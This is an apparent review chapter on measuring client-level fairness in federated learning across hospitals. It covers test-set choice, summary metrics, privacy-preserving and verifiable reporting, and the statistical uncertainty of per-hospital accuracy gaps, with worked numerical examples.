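Client-level fairness normally concerns the model's score on each hospital's own test set, which shows how well the model works for the kind of patients that hospital treats. The alternative is a common test set with patients from all the hospitals, but this may be hard to obtain. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Soltani, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls it impractical in many cases to assume that the server holds test data. *Federated Fairness Analytics* (Dilley, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues, 2024) adds that collecting a representative set would violate the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

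If all hospitals use the same model, a common test set gives them all the same score, so it cannot show unfairness between them. It is more useful for personalised models, where it shows how well C's model would work on patients unlike C's own. C might want to know this if its mix of patients is changing. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) tests each client's model on the client's own data and on a common set that contains every class. It reports separate scores for classes missing from the client's training data and for the two rarest classes in that data. *FedAvg for HAR* (2026), a study of models that recognise physical activities, calls the result on a client's own data personalised accuracy and the result on a common set generalisation accuracy.

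*FedKPer* (2026) reports results for medical images on both the client's own data and a common set, and averages the two into one measure of balance. A model that scores 90% on the client's own data and 50% on the common set gets the same average as one that scores 70% on both. For a hospital whose patients will stay much the same, the first model is clearly better.

A client's own test set has a serious weakness if nearly all its records have the same outcome. Consider the F1 score:

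$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of sick patients that the model flags, $FP$ the number of healthy patients it flags, and $FN$ the number of sick patients it misses. Suppose a specialist clinic has 50 test patients, all of whom have the disease. A model that flags everybody has $TP = 50$ and no errors, so its F1 is a perfect 1, although it has learned nothing. Its accuracy is also 100%, and the AUC is undefined because there are no healthy patients to compare with. On a common set of 400 sick and 1,600 healthy patients, the same model would have an F1 of only 0.33.

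The main score in *Perplexity Predicts Protection* uses the whole common test set but averages F1 only over the classes that the client holds. If the test set covers four equally common news topics and the client holds only one, a model that always predicts that topic scores 0.4, because three quarters of its predictions are wrong. Without the texts on other topics, this useless model would score 1.

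This restricted score measures whether a client's model can recognise the client's own classes without wrongly assigning other examples to them, but not how well the model works for that client's patients. In the three hospitals' common test set, four fifths of the patients would come from A, so C's score would depend mostly on patients unlike its own.

Real hospitals seldom have only one class, but the same problem can occur in a milder form. At a hospital where 90% of the test patients have the disease, flagging every patient gives an F1 of 0.95. The easiest safeguard is to report, next to the model's result at each hospital, the score a constant prediction would get there.

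### Models to compare with

C can't tell from a score of 74% alone whether the federation treated it well or badly, so it needs to test other models on the same patients. *FedAvg for HAR* compares a model trained by each client alone, a model trained on all clients' data in one place, and the federated model. Judging a method designed for fairness also requires a comparison with plain FedAvg.

The table shows accuracy for the three hospitals. The pooled model is an additional assumption. Its error rates are 10% in group 0 and 28% in group 1.

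| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 89% | 83% | 65% |
| Trained on pooled data | 88.2% | 84.6% | 75.6% |
| FedAvg | 88% | 84% | 74% |
| Worst-client model | 85% | 83% | 78% |

A hospital's gain from joining is FedAvg's accuracy minus that of the hospital's own model, which is the loss gap with its sign reversed. The difference between the pooled model and FedAvg is the accuracy lost by keeping the records apart. C loses only 1.6 points this way, so better averaging on the server could not help C much unless it also gave C's patients more weight. The effect of the fairness method is the worst-client model's accuracy minus FedAvg's, which is a gain of four points for C and a loss of three for A.

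Comparing the worst-client model only with C's own model would credit the fairness method with a gain of 13 points, nine of which plain FedAvg already provides. A comparison is also misleading if the researchers tune their own method more carefully than the others. Irshaid and colleagues, who developed FedPCD, tried several values for each method that had a setting to tune, and gave all the methods the same division of the data, starting parameters and test records.

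Pooled training is usually possible only in simulations, but a real federation can still make the other comparisons.

### Summarising the results

With three hospitals, a report can list all three accuracies. Larger federations need a summary, and different summaries can favour different models. The table applies six summaries to the FedAvg model, the worst-client model and the earlier model that errs on 30% of patients at every hospital. The variance here is the sum of squared deviations from the unweighted mean divided by three, so the figures are smaller than in the earlier tables, which divided by two.

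| Summary | FedAvg | Worst-client model | 30% errors everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weighted by records | 87% | 84.5% | 70% |
| Unweighted mean | 82% | 82% | 70% |
| Lowest accuracy | 74% | 78% | 70% |
| Range | 14 points | 7 points | 0 |
| Variance (squared points) | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| Jain's index | 0.995 | 0.999 | 1 |

The weighted mean is the share of all patients who get a correct prediction, so A largely determines it. The unweighted mean counts every hospital equally, but it is the same for the first two models because A and B together lose as many points as C gains. The model that is worst for every hospital ranks first on the range, the variance and Jain's index. Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) found in *FLAM* that studies use both kinds of mean, and they ask researchers to state which one they used.

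The lowest accuracy directly measures worst-client fairness, but it depends on a single client and therefore partly on chance. For this reason, *Perplexity Predicts Protection* also reports the tenth percentile. Other studies average the accuracy of the worst-served tenth of clients. Neither measure helps much in a federation of three hospitals, because a tenth of the clients is less than one hospital. The range depends on only two clients, the best and the worst, so it is also partly due to chance, and it tends to grow with the number of clients.

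Jain's index comes from research on computer networks, where engineers use it to check whether users get equal shares of capacity. For $K$ clients with accuracies $x_1, \dots, x_K$, it is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_k x_k\right)^2}{K \sum_k x_k^2}.$$

Jain's index is 1 if all the accuracies are equal and $1/K$ if only one of the $K$ clients has an accuracy above zero. Dilley and colleagues prefer it to the variance, which has no fixed upper limit and is hard to compare between systems.

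However, the index barely changes in response to differences that matter in medicine. For accuracies of 88%, 84% and 74%, the sum is 246 and the sum of squares is 20,276, so $J = 246^2 / (3 \times 20{,}276) \approx 0.995$. This looks almost perfect despite the 14-point range because $J = 1/(1 + c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Here $c$ is about 0.07, so $c^2$ is only about 0.005. The same formula gives 0.903 for the error rates of 12%, 16% and 26%, although the hospitals and the model are the same.

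Results from Irshaid and colleagues show how misleading the spread can be. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, among 100 clients. AFL had the lowest standard deviation across clients in all six settings, but its average accuracy was only 5.6% to 14.6%, compared with 18.3% to 36.5% for the best method in each setting. The table shows one of these settings, with a moderately uneven division and five clients in each round.

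| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Worst tenth | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 10.5% | 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.806 |
| FedAvg | 14.4% | 6.5 | 5.2% | 0.830 |
| CRAFT | 23.2% | 7.4 | 11.6% | 0.907 |
| FedPCD | 28.2% | 7.4 | 16.7% | 0.934 |

AFL is the fairest method by standard deviation alone, although its worst-served clients did worse than those of any other method. Accuracies close to zero have little room to differ. Jain's index corrects for this by dividing by the mean, and AFL ranks last on it in this setting. But a model with 10% accuracy at every client would still get a perfect score. Any measure of spread needs to be reported with the average, and preferably with the result of the worst-served clients as well.

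### How the results leave the institution

The test can take place inside each hospital. The server sends the finished model, and the hospital runs it on its test records and sends back only the results. This works even if the hospitals didn't train the model together. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale example, a competition for models that outline brain tumours on scans. The organisers tested models at 32 institutions, 24 of which had supplied no training data. The models worked well on average, but their performance dropped at some institutions. The competition's software, described in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, ran 41 models across six continents.

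If the server also wants an overall result, the figures the hospitals need to send depend on the measure. Averaging their accuracies, weighted by each hospital's number of test records, gives the same result as pooling all the records. Most other measures can't be averaged this way. Suppose A has 160 sick patients among its 1,600 test records and the model catches 144 of them, or 90%. C has 20 sick patients among 40 records, and the model catches 10, or 50%. Weighting the two rates by the number of records gives 89%, but the model caught 154 of the 180 sick patients, or 85.6%.

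Stricker and colleagues trained models with four clients and compared averaged scores with the correct ones. The scores differed by up to 0.26 for $R^2$ and 0.39 for one version of precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are right. They propose that clients send numbers the server can add up, such as counts of correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases for each class. The server then calculates the score from the totals.

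The AUC is more complicated because it compares every sick patient with every healthy one, including patients at different hospitals. *DPAUC* (2022) estimates the AUC from statistics that each client calculates at a series of thresholds. About 100 thresholds balanced precision well against the noise the method adds for privacy.

These counts reveal information about a hospital's patients, and a hospital may not want competitors to see its error rate. Secure aggregation can hide the individual figures. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The server receives only the disguised figures, but the random numbers cancel in the total.

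The server can calculate the mean from totals alone. If the hospitals also submit the squares of their accuracies, it can calculate the variance and Jain's index. It cannot find the lowest accuracy, which worst-client fairness requires. In a small federation, the totals also give little privacy. If the server publishes the sum of the three accuracies, 246, and the sum of their squares, 20,276, hospital C can subtract its own 74%. The other two must add up to 172 and their squares to 14,800, so they must be 88% and 84%.

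Differential privacy protects individual patients more strongly by adding random noise, so that changing any one patient's record would leave the probability of the published figure almost the same. For a count, the noise typically comes from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the standard deviation is about 2.8 patients at every hospital, whatever its size. Dividing this by the number of test records gives 0.2 percentage points at A, 0.8 at B and 7 at C, which is half the gap between C and A.

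*DPAUC* also found that its estimates became more stable when each client had more records. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) found that, with another kind of noise, using ten times as many test records divided the standard deviation of the AUC by roughly the square root of ten.

*Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) reports more encouraging results, with errors in the AUC below 0.005 even under its strictest privacy model. Its clients were individuals with one record each, and accuracy was good with about 10,000 to 100,000 of them. This is reassuring for a federation of phones that needs one overall figure, but it does not help to measure the result at a hospital with 40 test patients. For three hospitals that know one another, a contract limiting who may see the exact counts is probably better than adding noise,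 although it gives patients a weaker privacy guarantee.

### Checking that the reports are true

A hospital may have reasons to misreport its results. Under AFL or q-FFL, a client that exaggerates its loss gets more weight, and under EAGLE it gets more weight if it exaggerates how well it could do alone. Dilley and colleagues mention a similar problem when clients report their own contributions and the server cannot verify them.

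Soltani and colleagues describe a method in which each client tests the shared model on its own data, while the server tests the client's model on a benchmark dataset. If the two sets of results disagree, the client's labels may be unreliable. The server needs benchmark data for this, and the method could make C's labels look unreliable simply because its patients are different.

A stricter check uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs for test results.

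1. The server publishes the model, a maximum loss and a number that is valid only for this round, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
2. Each client calculates its loss on its own data.
3. If the loss is below the maximum, the client sends a proof of this. Otherwise it reports a failure or sends nothing.
4. The server checks the proofs and counts how many clients passed.

This fits worst-client fairness well. If all three hospitals prove that their error rates are below 30%, the federation knows that the worst rate is below 30% without learning the exact rates. It does not learn how far apart the hospitals' rates are. With a limit of 20%, A and B would pass and C would fail, which would still reveal C's weak result.

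On images of handwritten digits, a client needed about half a second to produce a proof, and the server a third of a second to check it. But Commey and colleagues acknowledge that their current version proves only that a number is below the limit, not that the client obtained it by running the model. A complete proof would take considerably more work, especially for a large network. The protocol also does not tie the proof to a fixed set of records, so a hospital could choose its easiest patients.

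Other proofs cover aggregation, the step in which the server combines the clients' training updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lets the public check that the server followed the agreed rules for this step. The check would reveal a server that secretly ignored C's updates, but it doesn't measure how well the model works for C's patients.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for checking group fairness. Each institution counts its patients in the four combinations of group and prediction, adds noise and encrypts the counts. The server can add up the encrypted counts without reading them. A minimum number of institutions must then cooperate to decrypt the totals, which they use to calculate the federation's gap in demographic parity. In a test with 30 simulated hospitals,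 using this measurement to adjust the model reduced the gap from 23.1 to 3.1 percentage points, while the AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.857.

The system verifies only the global gap between groups, so it would miss local gaps that cancel out, and it does not measure the error rate at each institution. To detect cheating, it requires institutions to prove that every count lies between zero and their number of records, but the proof would still succeed if the model flagged 12 of C's patients in group 1 and C reported 5. Ali and colleagues' limit on the measurement error is inversely proportional to the size of the smaller group, so the check is least reliable for small minorities.

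A proof about a calculation cannot show that the records are genuine. Hospitals could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their test sets before training begins, which would prevent them from swapping difficult patients for easy ones later. An auditor bound by confidentiality could then visit a hospital, confirm that the records match the fingerprint, compare a sample of them with the patients' files and rerun the test.

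## Telling a real gap between institutions from chance

Even an honest test at hospital C leaves much to luck, because C can hold out only about 40 records. Suppose the shared model classifies 30 of them correctly, or 75%. With 40 other patients from the same hospital, it might have got 27 right, or 33. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ records, the Wilson interval is

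$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives 95% confidence. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for comparing a medical model's performance between groups, use this interval for accuracy. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails in small samples. If the model got all 40 of C's patients right, that formula would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%.

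| Hospital | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,408 of 1,600 | 88% | 86% to 90% |
| B | 302 of 360 | 84% | 80% to 87% |
| C | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |

The measured gap between A and C is 13 points. Combining their intervals gives a range of about 2 to 28 points for the true gap. C's patients therefore probably get worse results, but the disadvantage could be slight or severe.

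### The worst of many hospitals

This reasoning assumes that someone chose to compare A and C before seeing the results. If the federation picks out its worst-served hospital after seeing them, it will tend to pick one whose result was made worse by chance.

Suppose ten hospitals have 40 test records each, and the model's true accuracy is 85% at all of them. The standard error of each hospital's measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/40}$, or 5.6 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten independent normal measurements is about 3.1 standard errors, so the best and worst hospitals would typically be 17 points apart by chance. The table shows the expected gap for other numbers of hospitals and records, also assuming no true differences.

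| Test records per hospital | 3 hospitals | 10 hospitals | 50 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 points | 17 points | 25 points |
| 360 | 3 points | 6 points | 8 points |
| 1,600 | 1.5 points | 3 points | 4 points |

The lowest of the ten results would average about 76%, nine points below the true accuracy. If the federation then retrained the model to help that hospital and tested it on 40 new patients there, the hospital's measured accuracy would rise by about nine points on average, even if the new model were no better than the old one.

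Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022, *De-biasing "bias" measurement*) examined six common measures of the differences between groups, including the range and the variance, and found that sampling noise inflates all of them. They studied demographic groups, but the mathematics is the same for hospitals. Removing small groups can reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalise people who are already poorly served. In the brain-tumour competition, Zenk and colleagues left sites with fewer than 40 cases out of their plot of results by site, a cutoff that Hospital C would only just have met.

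### Subtracting the noise from the spread

For the variance, one can calculate the inflation exactly. Let $Y_k$ be the measured accuracy at hospital $k$, $\mu_k$ the true accuracy and $\sigma_k^2$ the sampling variance of $Y_k$. With variances that divide by $K-1$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

To estimate the true variance, one subtracts the average sampling variance from the observed one:

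$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\; \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k}\right).$$

The accuracies of 88%, 84% and 75% at hospitals A, B and C have an observed variance of 44 squared points. Their sampling variances are 0.7, 3.7 and 46.9, which average 17. Subtracting 17 from 44 leaves 27, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about five points between hospitals.

But an estimate from three hospitals is very unstable. If the model had got 27 of C's patients right instead of 30, the corrected variance would be 98. Statisticians have the same problem when they combine a small number of clinical trials. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) found in simulations that the usual intervals contain the true value much less often than the intended 95%, while one common adjustment makes them so wide that they almost always contain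 it.

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval for a measure with no simple formula. One draws many new samples from the test records, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. Lum and colleagues show that this goes badly wrong for the variance between groups. The test records already contain sampling noise, and drawing from them again adds a second round of it. Their "double-corrected" estimator therefore subtracts about twice as much from each bootstrap sample:

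$$\left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k},$$

averaged over the groups, where $Y_k^*$ is the accuracy in the bootstrap sample. They tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

| | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups equally well served | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
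| Groups served unequally | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The correction can change a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, and compared the share of high earners it correctly identified in each racial and age group. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between the groups, but the intervals with the double correction included zero.

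A test of homogeneity asks only whether all the hospitals could have the same true accuracy. If $\bar p$ is the accuracy over all test records together, the statistic is

$$X^2 = \sum_k \frac{n_k\,(Y_k - \bar p)^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

If the hospitals are equal, $X^2$ averages $K-1$ and roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. For A, B and C, $\bar p$ is 87% and $X^2$ is 9.6, well above the 5% threshold of 6.0. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true differences, is 0.008. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the three results.

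A result below the threshold would be much less informative. Suppose true accuracy was 85% at nine hospitals and 75% at the tenth, with 40 test records at each. The test would detect the difference only about one time in six.

### Borrowing information from the other hospitals

Since C's own result is so noisy, one can combine it with what the other hospitals' results suggest. This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. The estimate for hospital $k$ is

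$$\hat\mu_k = w_k Y_k + (1-w_k)\,m, \qquad w_k = \frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2},$$

where $m$ is the average over hospitals. A keeps 98% of the weight on its own result, so its estimate hardly moves. C keeps only 37%, and its estimate rises from 75% to about 80%.

According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), statisticians and regulators have proposed this kind of borrowing for subgroups in clinical trials, where estimates are imprecise and people tend to read too much into extreme ones. For the ten identical hospitals, it would correctly pull all the results towards 85%. But the true accuracy at C is 74%, and pooling has moved the estimate away from it. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which estimates educational results for small ethnic groups, describes how borrowing increases the error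 if a group really differs from those it borrows from. A federation that published only the pooled estimates would overstate the model's accuracy at its most unusual hospital.

Group composition can help. If the tests at A and B show error rates of 10% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, the expected accuracy at C, given its mix of patients, is 74%. Pooling C's result with this prediction gives an estimate between 74% and 75%, whatever the weights. A result far below 74% at C would be a reason to investigate, since something other than the patient mix, such as a faulty scanner, may be the cause.

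### Comparing two models on the same patients

The no-harm condition requires comparing the shared model with the one that C trained alone. If C tests both on the same 40 patients, it can use a paired test, whose result depends only on the patients that exactly one model gets right. Suppose both models are right about 23 patients, only the shared model about 7, only C's own model about 3, and neither about 7. The shared model is then 75% accurate and C's own is 65% accurate.

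Write $b$ for the 7 and $c$ for the 3. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

This gives a difference of 10 points with a standard error of 7.7, compared with 10.2 for two separate samples of 40 patients. Pairing reduces the error, but not enough to rule out chance. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about a third of the time. Even a 5 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.0625, so the smallest split that would reach the usual 5% threshold at C is 6 to 0.

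Medical researchers often skip such calculations. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reviewed 347 papers from a leading conference. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat existing ones, but only 13% of the papers on classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours) tested for significance. The median classification test set had 500 images, and the typical lead was one percentage point. From these figures, they estimated that 86% of the classification papers had more than a 5% chance of being wrong about which method was better, and that 58% had more than a 30% chance.

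Papers rarely report how often two models are right about the same images, so this rate had to be assumed, but the conclusion held across a range of assumed values. Confirming a one-point lead would take a test set at least eight times as large, or about 4,000 images.

Failing to find a significant loss does not show that a hospital is unharmed, since a small test will rarely find anything. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The hospital chooses the largest loss it would tolerate, $\delta$, and accepts the shared model only if

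$$d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}(d) > -\delta.$$

Suppose A and C both choose a margin of two points. At A, the shared model is one point worse than A's own. If only the shared model is right about 32 of A's patients and only A's own model is right about 48, the left side is −1.9 points, so the shared model passes. At C, the hospital that gains most from the federation, the left side is −2.7 points, so the shared model fails. Both results fit the evidence, because A can rule out a loss of more than two points and C can't. A's managers should not read the pass as proof that the shared model does no harm.

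### How many records and how many tests

To compare two hospitals with true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

test records for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% threshold. For 85% and 80%, this is about 900 records at each hospital. If hospitals hold out a fifth of their data, they would need 4,500 records in total, and only A has that many. Against a benchmark of 85%, C's 40 test records would reliably reveal only a shortfall of about 20 points.

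Paired comparisons, which test two models on the same patients, need fewer records. If one model is right and the other wrong for 10% of patients, about 300 test records are enough to detect a five-point difference in accuracy between them. B has 360, so it could check whether joining the federation changed its accuracy by that much, although it could not reliably detect a five-point gap between itself and A.

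Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If a federation tests each of ten equally served hospitals at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, $m$. Holm's version is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

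Sutariya and Petersen also reduce the number of tests by comparing each group with everyone outside it. Ten hospitals then need 10 tests, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

| Hospital | Accuracy | Accuracy elsewhere | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 83% | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| C | 75% | 87% | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| B | 84% | 88% | 0.053 | 0.050 |

C's result just passes, but these p-values rely on an approximation that is doubtful for 40 records. An exact test gives C a p-value of about 0.03, which fails. A federation that chose its test after seeing the data could reach either conclusion.

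A gap that remains significant after correction does not necessarily mean the model is worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. In a test on skin images, Sutariya and Petersen found significant differences between groups in accuracy but not in AUC, and accuracy seemed to depend mainly on how common malignant lesions were in each group. On chest X-rays, the share of abnormal images that the model correctly identified differed between racial groups, again without a significant difference in AUC. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the same decision threshold produced different kinds of error.

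### Chance in training

The calculations so far have treated the model as fixed, but training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the records, which depend on a number called the seed. In simulations, researchers also divide a dataset among artificial clients at random, and a different division can change the results.

| Source of chance | What varies | How to measure it |
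|---|---|---|
| Test records | Which patients a hospital holds out | Calculate intervals from the counts |
| Training seed | The random choices during training | Train again with other seeds |
| Data partition | Which records each simulated client gets | Divide the dataset again |

*FedGPS* (2025) trained models on five partitions of the same images, with three seeds each. In some cases, changing only the seed moved accuracy by two points or more. The partition can matter more than the seed. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026), which fine-tuned language models, an uneven partition hardly changed the average final loss but raised the standard deviation between runs from at most 0.0016 to about 0.02. The worst client's score is especially sensitive. In one setting in *Perplexity Predicts Protection*, it varied by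 more than 0.25 across five partitions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Repeating an experiment takes a lot of computing time, so researchers often run it only once. *FedAdaVR* (2026) reports that most of its experiments used a single seed for this reason. With five runs, one can calculate an interval for the average difference between two methods:

$$\bar d \pm 2.776\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{5}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five differences. *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026) uses this formula and adds an important qualification. Where its runs share one fixed division into training and test data, the interval applies only to that division.

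The qualification matters greatly for hospital C. Suppose five training runs, all tested on the same 40 patients, give accuracies of 72.5%, 75%, 75%, 75% and 77.5%. The formula gives 75% plus or minus about two points. That fairly describes the variation between training runs, but the accuracy on C's future patients could still be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. More training runs would not narrow this wider range, because it comes from testing on only 40 patients.

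In a real federation, each hospital's patients determine the partition, so it isn't random. The federation needs uncertainty intervals computed over the test records to judge its finished model. If it is also choosing between training methods, it needs to run each one with several random seeds. Researchers who recommend a method to other federations also need to vary the partition.

### How published gains hold up

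Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, handled these problems with unusual care. They compared FedAvg with UPGrad, a rule that, like CRAFT and FedPCD, adjusts the combined update so that it does not work against any client. They used three simulated federations, with 10 or 15 runs and seven measures, four of which concerned fairness between clients. Testing seven measures on each of three federations made 21 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold was 0.05/21, or about 0.0024.

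In a federation of 20 clients with photographs of everyday objects, UPGrad raised the worst client's accuracy by 1.64 points on average and improved it in 12 of 15 runs. The p-value of 0.047 would count as significant in a single test, but it is far above the threshold corrected for multiple comparisons. Four results on average accuracy met that threshold, but none of the 12 on fairness did.

A small benefit is still possible, because all 12 estimates favoured UPGrad and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as those for the worst client and the worst tenth of clients do. Gwardys and colleagues do not treat the lack of significance as proof of no benefit. They require a separate test showing that the difference is within half a point before claiming that two methods are equivalent.

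Another federation had photographs of cats and dogs, with only 21 to 59 validation images per client. One more correct prediction raises a client's accuracy by 1.7 to 4.8 points, so UPGrad's gain of 1.18 points for the worst client is less than one image's worth. Its gain in overall accuracy, 0.52 points, appeared in all ten runs but shrank to 0.07 points when the researchers included images that the training procedure had left out. The procedure had skipped the last incomplete batch at each client, which always excluded the same fifth of the data. A p-value can't reveal this kind of problem, because every run repeats it.

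In a smaller study, *MedFL-Stress*, Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026) divided brain scans from 314 patients among four simulated hospitals and held out another 55 patients for testing. They left the images at the first hospital unchanged, altered the contrast at the second and the brightness at the third, and added noise and blur at the fourth. They used the Dice score to measure how well the models outlined tumours. The score is 1 if the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 if the two do not overlap.

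The gap between the best- and worst-served hospitals was 0.055 with pooled training and 0.085 with FedAvg. Naseer and colleagues conclude that differences between images account for most of the gap and that federation adds the remaining 0.030. This is plausible, but each figure comes from a single training run, and they acknowledge that they did not confirm the split with other seeds.

They did repeat the comparison between federated methods with five seeds, using fewer images per round. The p-values are for the difference from FedAvg at the worst-served hospital.

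| Method | Worst hospital's Dice score | Gap between best and worst | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.502 ± 0.018 | 0.087 ± 0.010 | |
| q-FedAvg | 0.508 ± 0.019 | 0.094 ± 0.010 | 0.436 |
| FedBN | 0.497 ± 0.033 | 0.086 ± 0.026 | 0.655 |
| FedProx | 0.487 ± 0.018 | 0.103 ± 0.012 | 0.019 |

q-FedAvg, the training method for q-FFL, had the highest score for the worst-served hospital in both experiments, but its lead over FedAvg could easily be due to chance. It had also narrowed the gap slightly in the single run, whereas over five seeds its average gap was wider than FedAvg's. FedProx, which penalises local training for moving far from the shared model, did worse than FedAvg. Naseer and colleagues call this significant, but they made three comparisons without correcting for them. The corrected threshold is 0.017, which FedProx's p-value of 0.019 narrowly misses.

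They also point out that every run had a positive gap between the best and worst hospitals. The gap is the highest score minus the lowest, so it can never be negative, and a positive gap alone is no evidence of unfairness. Its size is better evidence, since it was much larger than its variation between seeds. All four hospitals used the same 55 test patients, so differences between patients cannot explain the gap.

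A result from Naseer and Shoaib's *When More Parameters Hurt* (May 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. They classified news articles with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, and with a small network trained from scratch. They divided 120,000 articles very unevenly among ten clients, and the smallest client got 118. The worst client's accuracy was 30.7% with DistilBERT and 54.5% with the small network. Naseer and Shoaib concluded that pretrained models can harm the most disadvantaged clients, and suggested that the large clients' updates were overwriting what the smallest had learned.

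The experiment used one partition and one seed, which the paper lists as a limitation. The comparison is also uncertain because DistilBERT's worst-client accuracy was still swinging between 15% and 32% late in training, and because the small network did worse than DistilBERT for the worst client on a collection of tweets.

*Perplexity Predicts Protection*, a larger study by the same two researchers and three colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion. With five partitions for each combination of model and dataset, pretrained models helped the worst client on average in nine of ten combinations. Only two of these gains, both on medical abstracts, survived Holm's correction. For DistilBERT on news articles, the combination tested in the earlier study, the estimate changed from a loss to a gain of 0.091 (p = 0.112). The larger study also used a different score and trained both models for the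 same number of local epochs, while the earlier one gave the small network five times as many as the pretrained model. The researchers do not say how much each change contributed, so one cannot attribute the reversal to the earlier study's single partition alone.

### A test protocol for a federation

A federation of hospitals could adopt the following procedure.

1. Before training, the hospitals agree on the main measure, the smallest gap that would matter to patients, the tolerable loss $\delta$ and the exact tests. They record any later change and the reason for it, as the researchers behind *Perplexity Predicts Protection* did.
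2. Each hospital fixes its test patients and does not use them for training or tuning.
3. To choose between training methods, the federation runs each with at least five seeds and compares the results on validation data. It then selects one finished model.
4. Each hospital runs this model and its own local model on the same test patients. It reports how many patients both models got right, how many only one did, and how many neither did, separately for each demographic group.
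5. The federation publishes each hospital's accuracy with a Wilson interval, the result of the homogeneity test and the corrected variance. If it also publishes pooled estimates, it shows them next to the raw ones.
6. It compares each hospital with the others, using Holm's correction, and applies the non-inferiority test at every hospital.
7. For each hospital, it reports one of three verdicts: the test showed harm, ruled out harm greater than $\delta$, or could not settle the question.

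The non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the federation wants to claim that no hospital loses more than $\delta$. It can make the claim only if every hospital passes, so it makes a false claim only if a harmed hospital passes its own test, which has at most about a 5% chance of happening. This requirement also makes the claim hard to establish. If each of ten unharmed hospitals has an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, all ten will pass only 11% of the time.

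Hospital C can use its 40 test patients to check whether the model fails badly there, for example by getting half of them wrong, but not to tell whether the true accuracy is 74% or 80%, or whether the model works equally well for both groups. If the model is right about 7 of C's 8 test patients from group 0, the confidence interval for its accuracy on that group runs from 53% to 98%. For group 1, C can also use the 268 test patients at A and B if the model works equally well on that group at every hospital.

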